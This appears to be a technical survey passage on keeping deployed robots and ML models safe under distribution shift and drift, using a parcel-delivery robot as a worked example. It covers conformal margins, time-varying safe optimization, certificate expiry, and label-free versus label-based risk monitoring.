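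(weight of calibration errors above m + weight of the new case)/(total weight, including the new case) ≤ α

The formula includes a weight for the new case because that case's error might be larger than any in the trials. When all the weights are equal, the formula reduces to ordinary ranking.

Suppose wet cobbles made up 1% of test manoeuvres but make up 20% of manoeuvres on the customers' streets. Each trial on wet cobbles then gets a weight of 20, and every other trial gets a weight of about 0.81. If the engineers have 200 trials, two of them on wet cobbles, the total weight is 200. When the robot reaches wet cobbles, the new manoeuvre adds its own weight of 20, which is 20/220, or 9%, of the new total. Because 9% is above a 5% target, no finite margin can meet that target, and the robot has to refuse the manoeuvre. The engineers would need at least 380 trials in the same proportions for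 a finite margin to meet it.

Even when a finite margin exists, it has to be wide if rare cases carry large weights, because a single large error on wet cobbles can use up the whole allowance. The 200 trials in this example are worth about 43 equally weighted ones, by a common rule of thumb that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights.

The robot can estimate the weights without harm reports by counting surfaces with its camera. This works for a few distinct surfaces, but estimating the ratio for whole images or long sequences is much harder. Prinster and colleagues note that errors in the estimated ratio invalidate the guarantee, so their method caps a ratio that is already known. Reweighting doesn't correct for worn suspension, because the wear doesn't change the mix of surfaces.

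If the new streets have tram rails and the test course had none, the old frequency is zero and the ratio has no finite value. The engineers can make the robot refuse to operate there, run new trials, or assume that tram rails resemble something they have tested. *When Environments Shift* (2026) replaces the missing trials with synthetic ones. A generative model learns how behaviour varies with an observable quantity, such as traffic density, and produces calibration data for the value the robot observes. In simulation, a planner calibrated this way stayed safe under several changes. On a real street, its margin would be only as reliable as the synthetic data.

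### Common failures and missing failures

Feldman and colleagues tested how much the mix of failures matters. Their simulated drone could hit pillars in the upper or lower half of a room, and its starting position determined which collisions were more common. They calibrated three alarms on 25 crashes each, with a target miss rate of 5%. Flights that started in the upper half made up none of the data for one alarm, a quarter for another and half for the third. They then tested each alarm on five mixtures of starting positions, from all lower to all upper.

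The miss rate stayed near 5% for every mixture when the data included both kinds of failure, but when the data contained no flights from the upper half, it rose steeply as such flights became more common. The alarm covers only the area around each recorded crash, so a few crashes at a pillar may be enough to protect the space near it, while a pillar with no recorded crashes is left uncovered.

The formal bound is much less reassuring. If d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of failures (0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap), then with N recorded crashes:

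miss rate ≤ target + N/(N + 1) × (2d − d²)

Raising one failure type's share from a quarter to half gives a d of at most 0.25. The bound then allows a miss rate of 47%, but the measured rate was still about 5%. The bound was fairly close to the measurements only for the alarm that lacked one type of failure. An operator with a limited testing budget should therefore prioritize finding every kind of failure over matching their exact frequencies. But the experiment had only two kinds, and a real street may have others that nobody has thought to test.

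### Adapting without labels

Some methods use new, unlabelled cases to adjust a threshold calibrated on old ones. *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for image classifiers that return a set of possible labels. The method measures the entropy of the classifier's predictions on the new images, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many labels. It then enlarges the sets in proportion to a high quantile of this entropy, or to the square of that quantile. A second version also updates the classifier to make its predictions more certain.

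With a coverage target of 90%, the squared version with updates gave these results:

| New images | Coverage before | Coverage after | Average set size before | Average set size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 81% | 91% | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| Drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 50% | 80% | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| Photographs that mislead classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 3% | 30% | 3.4 | 10.1 |

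All these gains were measured in experiments, and Kasa and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses the statistical guarantee. It helped most where the classifier became less certain as it made more mistakes, and much less on images that classifiers tend to get wrong with confidence. In a test where image distortions gradually became more severe, their method's average coverage was 88%, close to the 90% of a method that received every correct label. But in its worst run of 128 images, their method missed the target by 20 percentage points, compared with 7 for the method with labels.

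Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use the classifier's guesses as labels for the new images. They prove a lower bound on coverage that depends on the classifier's loss on the old data and on an assumed limit to how far the images of each class have shifted. Unlabelled images are not enough to verify that limit. Their rule for adjusting the threshold is a heuristic, which improved coverage in experiments but produced larger prediction sets.

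*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise proves an upper bound on how much coverage can be lost to a shift, and estimates it from the structure of scores on unlabelled data. The evidence that the method reduces this loss is again empirical. For the parcel robot, such methods might widen the margin on an unfamiliar surface that makes the model uncertain. They would not adjust it for worn suspension if the images and predictions stayed the same.

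### The other approaches under the same changes

The table shows what each of the five approaches should do for the parcel robot, judging by how the approach works. The last three columns assume that the policy stays the same.

| Approach | New policy, same streets | Tested surface becomes common | Untested surface | Worn suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bound | Holds if tests covered the new speeds | Holds if the bound covers that surface | No guarantee | Holds only if the bound has room to spare |
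| Pessimistic estimate | Discourages actions that are rare in the data | Depends on the estimate for that surface | Depends on the penalty | Only a fixed allowance helps |
| Wider margin where unsure | Widens for unfamiliar actions | Already wider if data were scarce | Widens if the models disagree | Widens only if the robot's motion also becomes less predictable |
| Calibrated margin | Holds approximately with a capped ratio | Holds with correct weights and enough trials | No guarantee | Fails without warning |
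| Continued feedback | Adjusts after some queries | Adjusts after some queries | Adjusts after some queries | Adjusts after some queries |

Pessimistic estimates and capped policies can both use the ratio of new to old action probability. The safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues raises its estimate of harm according to this ratio, while Prinster and colleagues cap it. The cap comes directly from the risk target and the test records, but nothing ties the critic's penalty weight to a 5% risk target, so the engineers have to find a suitable value by trial.

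Continued feedback is the only approach that should respond to all four changes, but it causes extra violations until enough answers arrive. The bounds of Skalse and colleagues also assume that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance, an assumption that may fail if pedestrians react to the robot's margin.

A margin can also respond to prediction errors that the agent observes. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, trained a simulated driving agent at 20 to 30 metres per second, then let it drive faster. The agent predicted its distance to the nearest vehicle, tracked its recent errors, and switched from a fast policy to a safe one when the prediction plus a margin indicated danger. Each run ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. With speeds of up to 50 metres per second, the fast policy lasted 13.3 seconds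 on average and the switching policy lasted 34.9, but the switching policy drove more slowly, at 25 metres per second instead of 36. In a test with speeds of up to 40 metres per second, switching allowed faster driving at the same level of safety than ensembles or another common uncertainty method.

Huang and colleagues also gave agents the margin as an input and let them learn how to use it. None of these agents did as well as the simple switch. One likely reason is that the margin was always small during training, so the agents never learned what to do when it was large. An engineer who relies on a learned response to uncertainty should test it with large margins before release.

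### An experiment that would separate them

These studies test different methods on different tasks, so their results do not show how the five approaches rank. A fair comparison would use one simulator that records every violation but hides the record from the robot. Engineers would give each method the same labelled trials and tune it to a 5% violation rate. They would then introduce the four changes in the table one at a time, followed by a test that combines a new policy with worn suspension.

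The method that uses continued feedback would need a fixed number of queries after release. The other methods should get the same number of extra trials before release, or the comparison would partly measure the value of more data. The engineers would also have to count refused deliveries, since a robot that refuses every delivery causes no violations.

Distinguishing a 5% violation rate from a 10% one with 80% probability takes about 435 deliveries per method and condition. Testing five methods under four separate changes would take about 8,700 deliveries, which is feasible in simulation. Deliveries on the untested surface would show whether disagreement between models gives better protection than a fixed allowance. Deliveries with worn suspension would show how many violations continued feedback prevents and how many happen before the first useful feedback arrives.

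## Should the margin grow the longer the agent goes without feedback?

The answer depends on whether the link between action and harm is stable, which the parcel robot can't measure without harm reports. Suspension usually wears out gradually. If the wear adds a little more shock each month, a margin that was right at release eventually becomes too narrow, and the robot gets no report when that happens. If nothing wears, the same margin stays right for years, and widening it only slows the robot down.

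Most methods assume that safety constraints remain valid after deployment. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this assumption as a key limitation of existing approaches. The alternative is to treat time without feedback as a source of uncertainty, so that the margin widens when reports stop, unlike the self-tuning margin, which narrowed.

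### Confidence intervals that widen with time

Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, present TVSafeOpt, a method for tuning machines whose safe settings change. It extends SafeOpt, which tunes a machine while avoiding unsafe settings. Both use a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a value and a standard deviation for each setting from measurements of similar settings. SafeOpt assumes that a safe setting stays safe. TVSafeOpt assumes only that a setting's slack, its distance from the safety limit, changes by at most L per step. Each step works as follows:

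1. The algorithm takes the previous confidence interval for each setting's slack and extends it by L in both directions.
2. It calculates a second interval from the Gaussian process and keeps the overlap of the two.
3. It permits a setting if the lower end of its interval is at least L. It can also permit a similar setting, after subtracting an allowance for the difference.
4. It tries one permitted setting and measures the result.

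The set of permitted settings can shrink, and the algorithm stops if the set becomes empty. Li and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, every permitted setting is safe at every step if L and the model's other assumptions are correct.

The lower end of the interval follows a simple rule:

proven slack now = max(previous proven slack − L, lower end from the Gaussian process)

The algorithm assumes a new measurement at every step, so its behaviour without measurements is inferred from this rule and is not a published result. As the data age, the Gaussian process becomes less certain, and the lower end of its interval eventually becomes too low to affect the result. The first term alone then determines the proven slack, which falls by L at every step.

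Suppose the engineers prove that a kerb crossing produces a shock of at most 8.5 g at release, which leaves 1.5 g of slack. If the shock can rise by at most 0.1 g a week, the proof covers 15 weeks. TVSafeOpt would stop a week earlier, because its third step keeps one L in reserve. A slower crossing with 4 g of slack would stay permitted for 40 weeks, so the robot would lose its fastest manoeuvres first.

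### Steady drift and random drift

The bound allows for drift that always goes in the harmful direction. If weekly changes are independent and equally likely to help or harm, many of them cancel. *On Controller Tuning with Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (Brunzema, von Rohr and Trimpe, 2022) models a machine's changes this way, as a Wiener process. The expected value stays the same, and the variance grows in proportion to the time since the last measurement. In earlier models, predictions returned to their starting assumptions as data aged, which suits temporary changes better than lasting ones.

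If the parcel robot's drift has a weekly standard deviation of 0.1 g, the variance of its prediction error after n weeks is 1 + 0.01n. The margin for a 1% risk is then:

2.33 × √(1 + 0.01n)

The table compares this with a steady rise of 0.1 g a week. The last two columns show the chance of a violation if the margin stays at 2.33 g.

| Time since last test | Margin needed, random drift | Margin needed, steady drift | Violations at 2.33 g, random drift | Violations at 2.33 g, steady drift |
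|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 2.33 g | 2.33 g | 1% | 1% |
| 13 weeks | 2.47 g | 3.63 g | 1.4% | 15% |
| 26 weeks | 2.61 g | 4.93 g | 1.9% | 61% |
| 52 weeks | 2.87 g | 7.53 g | 3.0% | 99.8% |

After a year, random drift adds 0.54 g to the margin and steady drift adds 5.2 g, although the weekly changes are of similar size. Engineers therefore need to know whether the drift has a direction. Drift from wear usually does, and Brunzema and colleagues note that friction tends only to increase. Even a trend of 0.02 g a week adds up to 1.04 g in a year, about twice the allowance for random drift, so engineers should add any expected trend to the margin separately.

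The 1% is also an average over robots. After a year, one robot in twenty will have randomly drifted by at least 1.19 g in the harmful direction. Even with a margin of 2.87 g, such a robot causes violations on at least 4.6% of its deliveries.

Calibrated margins can also become outdated. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) deals with gradual drift by giving older calibration cases less weight. This works well while new cases keep arriving, but the parcel robot gets no new trials after release, so all its trials lose weight together. Suppose it has 99 trials, each trial's weight starts at 1 and falls by 5% a week, and the new delivery has a weight of 1. After 32 weeks, the trials' total weight is just above 19, the minimum for a 5% target. From week 33, no finite margin meets the target.

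### What happens when a method ignores time

Li and colleagues first compared TVSafeOpt with SafeOpt on an artificial problem in which a circular safe region moves back and forth. Both methods started from one safe point, which later became unsafe at times. Because TVSafeOpt kept up with the change, every setting it permitted at the three moments shown was safe, while SafeOpt permitted many unsafe ones. TVSafeOpt also had 77.3% less regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best safe choice.

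The second test simulated a station with three gas compressors, where the aim was to minimize power use while demand, pressure and wear changed. TVSafeOpt would have allowed 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt, but its permitted sets also covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region, and its regret was 74.9% higher. Compared with a common method that replaces the curved safety limits with straight lines, TVSafeOpt would have allowed 97.6% fewer unsafe settings, and its regret was 208.1% higher.

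TVSafeOpt did not eliminate violations in the compressor test, but the test probably used a version of the method that the theorem doesn't cover. Li and colleagues describe a practical version that leaves L out when deciding whether to permit a setting, because such constants are hard to estimate. They probably used it here, because the experimental settings they list include no value for L. The results show that a model that accounts for time can help, but they don't test the guarantee. Both methods also received a measurement at every step.

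Real machines can fail when a method ignores changes over time. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) describes experiments in which part of a small drone's control system was changed partway through tuning. In simulation, a version of SafeOpt that kept trying new settings crashed in all 50 runs, and one that had stopped learning before the change never crashed. On real drones, with a larger change, each version crashed in two of ten runs. The paper's own method had no crashes. It returned to a backup controller and started learning again whenever measured performance differed too much from the prediction.

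The parcel robot can't make that comparison for shocks inside a parcel. It can stop exploring when its sensors are removed, which the simulation suggests is safer than continuing to explore with old data. But on real drones, the version that had stopped learning still crashed in two of ten runs, so a robot that freezes its settings also needs to account for drift.

### Reaching safety before the evidence runs out

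An agent also needs somewhere safe to go when its permitted set shrinks. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, study this problem for rovers near the lunar poles, where changing light affects both power and visibility. Because safety changes over time, a rover can't count on returning to a place it previously found safe, since that place may have become dangerous by the time the rover gets there.

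Wachi and colleagues' algorithm therefore permits a move only if the rover can continue from there to a place that should still be safe at the next step. It predicts safety with a Gaussian process and subtracts an allowance for distance and time. It also chooses moves that should keep as many places as possible safe, even if later measurements are unfavourable. They tested it in two simulations, one using real lunar terrain data. They leave out sudden hazards, which a limit on gradual change does not cover.

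The same reasoning applies to a delivery. The robot's proof that a ramp is safe has to remain valid until the robot has come back up. If the proof expires at noon, the robot should not go down the ramp at 11:55 and then have to return after noon.

### Where a drift bound could come from

Engineers could estimate drift by wearing out a suspension on a test bench, or by measuring how much errors have grown in older robots from the fleet. Both methods can underestimate it. A bench may not reproduce winter roads, and a fleet sample may leave out robots the operator has already scrapped because of damage.

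Repeated evaluation gives a more direct estimate, but often an imprecise one. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) estimates how quickly an agent's performance drifts between evaluations, then calculates how uncertain a firm becomes about that performance if it stops evaluating and makes no changes. After about five weeks, the uncertainty is as large as the biggest change that followed any update during the study. The 95% interval for the five-week estimate is 1 to 21 weeks, so a cautious operator would have to act on the one-week figure.

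If the bound is too low, the agent keeps relying on evidence that is no longer valid. For example, if the parcel robot's shocks rise by 0.2 g a week instead of the assumed 0.1 g, the 1.5 g of slack is gone after seven and a half weeks, and by week 15 the shock could be 1.5 g above the limit. If the bound is twice as high as necessary, the robot stops after half the time it could safely have run. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that safety also depends heavily on the settings of the Gaussian process, and that poor choices have led to violations.

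*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) tests the effect of the bound directly. Its simulated robot starts with a large margin, assumed to be always safe, and tries to certify smaller ones as it drives. In a simple version of the test, the evidence for a margin starts at 1, grows by 5% after each step on which the prediction error stays within the margin, and shrinks by 45% after each larger error. The robot certifies the margin when the evidence reaches 20, which takes at least 62 steps.

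The certificate shows only that the risk was low enough at some point during the test, so the robot may use the certified margin only while the largest possible rise in risk since then fits within a buffer. In one set of experiments, the robot certified margins at a 20% risk per step of an error larger than the margin. The limit was 30%, which left a buffer of 10 percentage points. When no certificate meets this condition, the robot goes back to the large margin. It starts new tests every 50 steps so that new certificates can replace old ones.

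With slow drift, the average margin was 62% of the maximum in both a corridor and a maze. With drift ten times as fast, it stayed at almost 100%, because certificates expired about as fast as the robot could obtain them. When Trakas and colleagues set the bound on the rise in risk to zero, the risk passed its limit at least once in 16% of corridor runs with slow drift and 20% with fast drift. With the full bound, this happened in none of the 200 runs at either drift speed. The chosen confidence level allowed the risk to pass its limit in up to 20% of runs, so ignoring the rise did not clearly push violations above that rate, but it removed the guarantee.

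### An expiry date for the certificate

The operator can include the allowance for drift from the start and set an expiry date for the certificate, instead of widening the margin every week. With steady drift of 0.1 g a week, a fixed margin of 3.83 g gives the same protection at week 15 as one that starts at 2.33 g and grows. The fixed margin is 0.75 g wider on average over that period, but it is easier to check, and somebody has to look at the robot again when the certificate expires. With a growing margin, the operator could keep a robot at work for years without testing it, relying on a guess about drift.

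When the certificate expires, the operator has to retest the robot or switch to a fallback. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes what happens if new information never comes. Its monitor for radio networks hands control to a safe fallback whenever any state consistent with the measurements would be dangerous. If the measurements can't narrow down the state, the set of possible states grows without limit and the system stays in fallback permanently, where it is safe but no longer does its normal work.

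A simple formula shows how often to retest. Suppose the margin has to grow by k g a week, the robot makes N deliveries a week, each g of margin costs v per delivery, and a retest costs R. With T weeks between retests, the average weekly cost of drift is v × N × k × T/2 for delays plus R/T for testing. This is lowest when:

T = √(2R/(v × N × k))

With 100 deliveries a week, v = 1 and R = 80, the best interval between retests is four weeks if the drift is a steady 0.1 g a week. If the drift is random, with a weekly standard deviation of 0.1 g, the best interval is about 12 weeks, because the margin grows by only about 0.012 g a week at first. A retest that costs four times as much doubles the interval. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, the best interval likewise depends on the drift rate, the cost of an evaluation and the weight given to losses, but the paper gives no figure because the costs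 are unknown.

The formula assumes that each retest measures the current error exactly, but a retest of nine deliveries leaves a standard deviation of 0.33 g, as much uncertainty as 11 weeks of random drift adds. The engineers should therefore combine a small retest with earlier results instead of relying on the retest alone.

Risk also adds up over the intervals between retests. If the risk of a violation is 1% in each of 52 weekly intervals, a bound in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) guarantees only a 59% chance of a year without one.

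Operators can also renew a certificate by checking recent work. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) take a random sample of a model's recent cases, obtain the correct answers, and calculate an upper bound on the error rate. If the bound is above the limit, the model stops deciding alone and hands cases over while the system prepares a stronger response, such as retraining. In tests on two image collections and an artificial data stream, the method had almost no safety violations and did better than retraining on a schedule. For the parcel robot, 59 test deliveries without a violation would let engineers conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 5%, if they checked only once. The result describes the recent past, so it starts to go out of date immediately.

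Retesting on fixed dates can waste effort when little has changed. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) followed a prediction model over nine yearly periods. Updating the model when there were signs of drift cost 73% less than retraining it every year and lost only a little accuracy. An operator could use such alarms to bring a retest forward, but would need to be confident that the alarm would detect the harmful change before postponing one.

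The date also has to allow for delays. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that an old model keeps making decisions until its replacement is ready. If a retest takes three weeks to arrange and complete, the operator of a robot with a 15-week certificate has to start it by week 12 or have a fallback ready for week 15.

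## Can monitoring without outcomes replace harm reports?

An operator who allows for drift has to keep a wide margin even if nothing wears out. Keeping a modest margin and widening it only when software detects trouble would reduce losses. For the parcel robot, a permanent margin of 2.64 g would hold violations to 5% even with a worn suspension, but it adds about 0.6 to the loss on every delivery while the suspension is sound. With a reliable alarm, the robot could stay at 1.64 g until it needed the wider margin.

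Such an alarm would have to rely on label-free monitoring, which uses only a deployed model's inputs and outputs, such as camera images, predicted shocks and confidence scores. The uncertainty filters described earlier use similar information to block single actions, but a monitor is meant to detect whether harm has become more common over many cases.

### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose the robot works in one of two worlds. In the first, nothing has changed since testing, and the 1.64 g margin fails on 5% of deliveries. In the second, the suspension has worn in a way that adds 1 g to the shock inside each parcel but leaves the robot's speed and tilt as they were, so the margin fails on 26%. The images, predictions and chosen speeds have the same distribution in both worlds. A label-free monitor works from those records alone, so:

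P(alarm in the second world) = P(alarm in the first world)

If the engineers limit false alarms to 10%, the monitor will detect the wear at most 10% of the time, however sophisticated it is.

Analysing the same records in more depth doesn't distinguish the two worlds. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, monitors feature attributions, which divide each prediction among the inputs that produced it. These attributions were more sensitive to changes in a model's behaviour than direct comparisons of the data. But they depend only on the model and its inputs, so they too would be the same in both worlds.

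Engineers can tell the worlds apart only if they observe some outcomes or add an assumption, for example that each situation still causes as much harm as it did in testing. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) likewise state in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that unlabelled data cannot, in general, determine a model's performance without assumptions linking its confidence in testing to its correctness after release.

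### Tracking harm when outcomes arrive

The later label-free methods adapt a test that does use outcomes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, wanted an alarm that ignores harmless changes and that an operator can check after every case. It works as follows:

1. Before release, the engineers use labelled cases to calculate U, an upper bound on the average loss in testing.
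2. After each new outcome, they calculate L, a lower bound on the average loss since release.
3. They raise an alarm if L is greater than U plus a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. With an ordinary bound, each new check adds another chance of error. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, an ordinary bound designed to have a 10% error rate soon exceeded that rate when they recalculated it as data arrived.

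If both bounds are correct, an alarm means that the average loss since release is above the old average plus the tolerance. A false alarm can therefore happen only if at least one bound is wrong, so the chance of ever raising one is at most the sum of the bounds' error rates. This result requires losses to have an upper limit and cases to be independent, but the harm can change in any way over time.

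In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave a classifier distorted images of handwritten digits. Shifting the digits was the only distortion that consistently raised its error rate by more than the 10-point tolerance, although it was arguably the mildest to a human eye. An alarm based on how different the images looked could easily have ranked the distortions wrongly. Their method can use outcomes that arrive late, but the parcel robot never receives any.

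### Predicting which cases go wrong

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing outcomes with a second model, trained to predict the first model's errors. These predictions can be poor as long as they usually rank large errors above small ones. Using labelled cases, the method tries many pairs of thresholds, one for the true error and one for the predicted error. Among the pairs for which at most 20% of the flagged cases had small errors, it picks the one that catches the most large errors. After release, it counts how many cases exceed the predicted-error threshold.

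Suppose that in testing, the second model correctly flags 4% of the robot's deliveries as violations and wrongly flags another 1% that are harmless. If it later flags 20% of deliveries, the engineers subtract 1 percentage point and infer that at least 19% are violations, before allowing for chance. This assumes that, on average since release, the model has wrongly flagged no more than 1% of all deliveries. If so, the limit on false alarms also holds.

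The assumption does not protect against missed harm. With the worn suspension, the second model still flags 5% of deliveries. More of these are now violations, so the harmless share falls and the assumption holds. But the inferred violation rate is still 4%, while the true rate is 26%.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on thousands of artificial shifts in data on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They created the shifts by removing certain groups from the training data and bringing them back after release. The method detected 83% of the shifts that the same test would have detected with true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors directly detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

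Natural shifts were harder to detect. For each US state, Amoukou and colleagues trained a model on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states over five years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and its alarms came about 430 cases after the shift on average. Fewer than 2% of the alarms were false. Any rise in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been tiny, but the low false-alarm rate did not mean that the monitor detected most harmful shifts.

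### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

Some deployed models adjust their own parameters to new, unlabelled inputs, a practice known as test-time adaptation. This can help when conditions change, but it can also make a model much worse. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, monitor such models through their uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability of the most likely class. Their lower bound is:

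average loss ≥ τ × (share of uncertain cases now − share of uncertain cases with low loss in testing)

Here τ is the threshold between low and high loss. The bound holds because each high-loss case contributes at least τ. As before, the subtraction removes cases that look bad but are not.

Its assumption is weaker than that of Amoukou and colleagues because it allows the share of uncertain cases with low loss to rise after release, as long as the rise is no greater than the share of high-loss cases that the monitor misses. The missed cases then at least offset the additional false alarms.

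Adaptation often makes a model more confident, whether or not it has become more accurate. The method therefore sets a new uncertainty threshold after each update by running the updated model on the same 1,000 labelled cases from before release. The labels reveal whether the model has become confidently wrong on those cases.

Schirmer and colleagues limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 20%. On heavily distorted photographs, their monitor raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method, and it also worked on school portraits from later years. On later satellite images, the error rate rose but stayed within the 5-point tolerance, and the monitor correctly raised no alarm. When they deliberately adapted a model too fast, the model began to put every image in the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards.

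The monitor failed under severe shifts when the model adapted only its last layer, because this made its uncertainty scores too similar. A score based on the distance between an image and the typical member of its class worked better. The assumption also failed throughout one test of a model that did not adapt, so the method is less suitable for a fixed model such as the parcel robot's. Schirmer and colleagues point out that checking the assumption after release requires labels, which the operator lacks.

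### Correcting the predictions with a few real outcomes

A small number of outcomes removes the need for this kind of assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a model to guess the outcomes of unlabelled cases, then correct the result with labelled ones:

estimated risk = average guessed loss on unlabelled cases + average of (true loss − guessed loss) on labelled cases

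Suppose the guesses imply a 5% violation rate for the robot. On deliveries that carry a sensor, the guesses also imply 5%, but the sensors show 26%. The estimate is then 5% + (26% − 5%) = 26%. The method can therefore detect the worn suspension, but a monitor without outcomes cannot.

The limit on false alarms holds however bad the guesses are, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of current work. They could come from the random queries described earlier, but not from customer complaints, which aren't a random sample.

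Better guesses make the estimate more precise. A weight η sets how much the estimate relies on them. If the guesses are unrelated to the truth, the best weight is zero and the estimate uses only the labels. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases per step and a correlation of ρ between guessed and true losses, the best weight reduces the variance by a fraction ρ²/(1 + n/N). Zhang and colleagues used one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. With those numbers and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by 23%, about as much as it would with 30% more labels.

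In their image test, noise gradually increased until the risk passed its limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 when they used both labels and guesses, and at about step 800 when they used labels alone. The label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the test. In a second test, a small language model got harder questions from step 200, and its risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with guesses and step 530 without them. The guesses therefore shortened the delay by about 20% in the first test and 12% in the second, where a stronger model for guessing the answers shortened it further. The labels made detection possible without assumptions about the guesses.

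### How large the estimation errors are

An operator can estimate the current error rate and set the margin accordingly, without waiting for an alarm. Li and colleagues do this with a classifier's confidence. A model that is 90% confident on average should be right 90% of the time, but neural networks are usually overconfident. The method adjusts the confidence separately for each predicted class until it matches the accuracy on labelled data, then averages it over new unlabelled cases to estimate the accuracy there. The separate adjustments matter when a rare disease and a common harmless finding have different error rates.

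Li and colleagues tested a combination of such estimates on skin photographs and magnetic resonance images from other hospitals and scanners, and on artificially altered images. The table gives the average error in percentage points. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model finds, and the F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of the model's findings that are correct.

| Task | Measure estimated | Best earlier method | Combined method |
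|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying skin lesions and everyday photographs | Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Classifying skin lesions and everyday photographs | Sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Outlining parts of the heart | F1 score | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Outlining the prostate and brain lesions | F1 score | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| Outlining the prostate and brain lesions | Sensitivity | 14.8 | 10.4 |

In classification, overall accuracy was the easiest metric to estimate, but sensitivity is often more closely related to harm because it falls when a model misses disease. An average error of 10 points is too large for an operator who needs to tell a 5% miss rate from a 10% one. Li and colleagues designed the method for changes in equipment. They advise against relying on it when patients or the meaning of labels differ, and recommend a small labelled sample when the link between confidence and correctness may have changed.

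Faulty data can also look like a real change in the robot's surroundings. If its camera detects fewer cobblestones, the city may have repaved its streets, or mud may be covering the lens. Repaving makes deliveries safer and mud on the lens makes them more dangerous, but the surface counts can be identical. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies this ambiguity in a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. Recorded listening can fall because customers have lost interest, or because a database fault has replaced their listening figures with zeros.

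They compared three assumptions about the cause of such a shift. This table gives the error in the estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What really changed | Assume no change | Assume customers changed | Assume data are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Adjusting under the wrong assumption was worse than not adjusting. When both sources changed, adjusting under either assumption alone was also worse than not adjusting. The remedy is to record faults in the data system, for example by logging each failed lookup. Leest and colleagues reproduce the logged faults in old, labelled data and reweight those data to match the current customers. With missing data in the subscription task, this reduced the average error in the F1 score from 11.2 to 6.8 points.

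Leest and colleagues also followed the subscription model over 12 weeks, during which they added five faults and outcomes arrived after 37 days. The estimates missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled from the week before. The added faults did not cause the decline, and the researchers did not establish what did. An operator who relied on the estimates would have learned of it about five weeks late.

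### When decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees

Even real outcomes can mislead if they come from an unrepresentative set of cases. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and the parcel robot measures no shock on a kerb it refuses to cross. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose half of 1,000 deliveries are on smooth streets, where 2% are violations, and half are on cobbled streets, where 20% are. A courier inspects 40% of the smooth-street deliveries and 10% of the cobbled-street ones. The courier finds 4 violations in 200 inspections on smooth streets and 10 in 50 on cobbled streets, for a combined rate of 5.6%, when the true rate is 11%. The engineers can correct this by dividing each result by its chance of inspection, so that each inspected smooth-street delivery counts 2.5 times and each cobbled-street one counts 10 times. The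 weighted total is 110 violations in 1,000 deliveries, which matches the true rate.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine this correction with the reweighting for covariate shift described earlier:

risk in the new place = average over the old place of [(new frequency/old frequency) × (1 if observed, otherwise 0)/(chance of being observed) × loss]

If 80% of deliveries in a new town are on cobbled streets, the formula gives 16.4%. A few heavily weighted cases can make this estimate unstable, so Ulichney and Coston also predict the loss for every case in the new place and use the weighted outcomes only to correct those predictions, much as Zhang and colleagues do.

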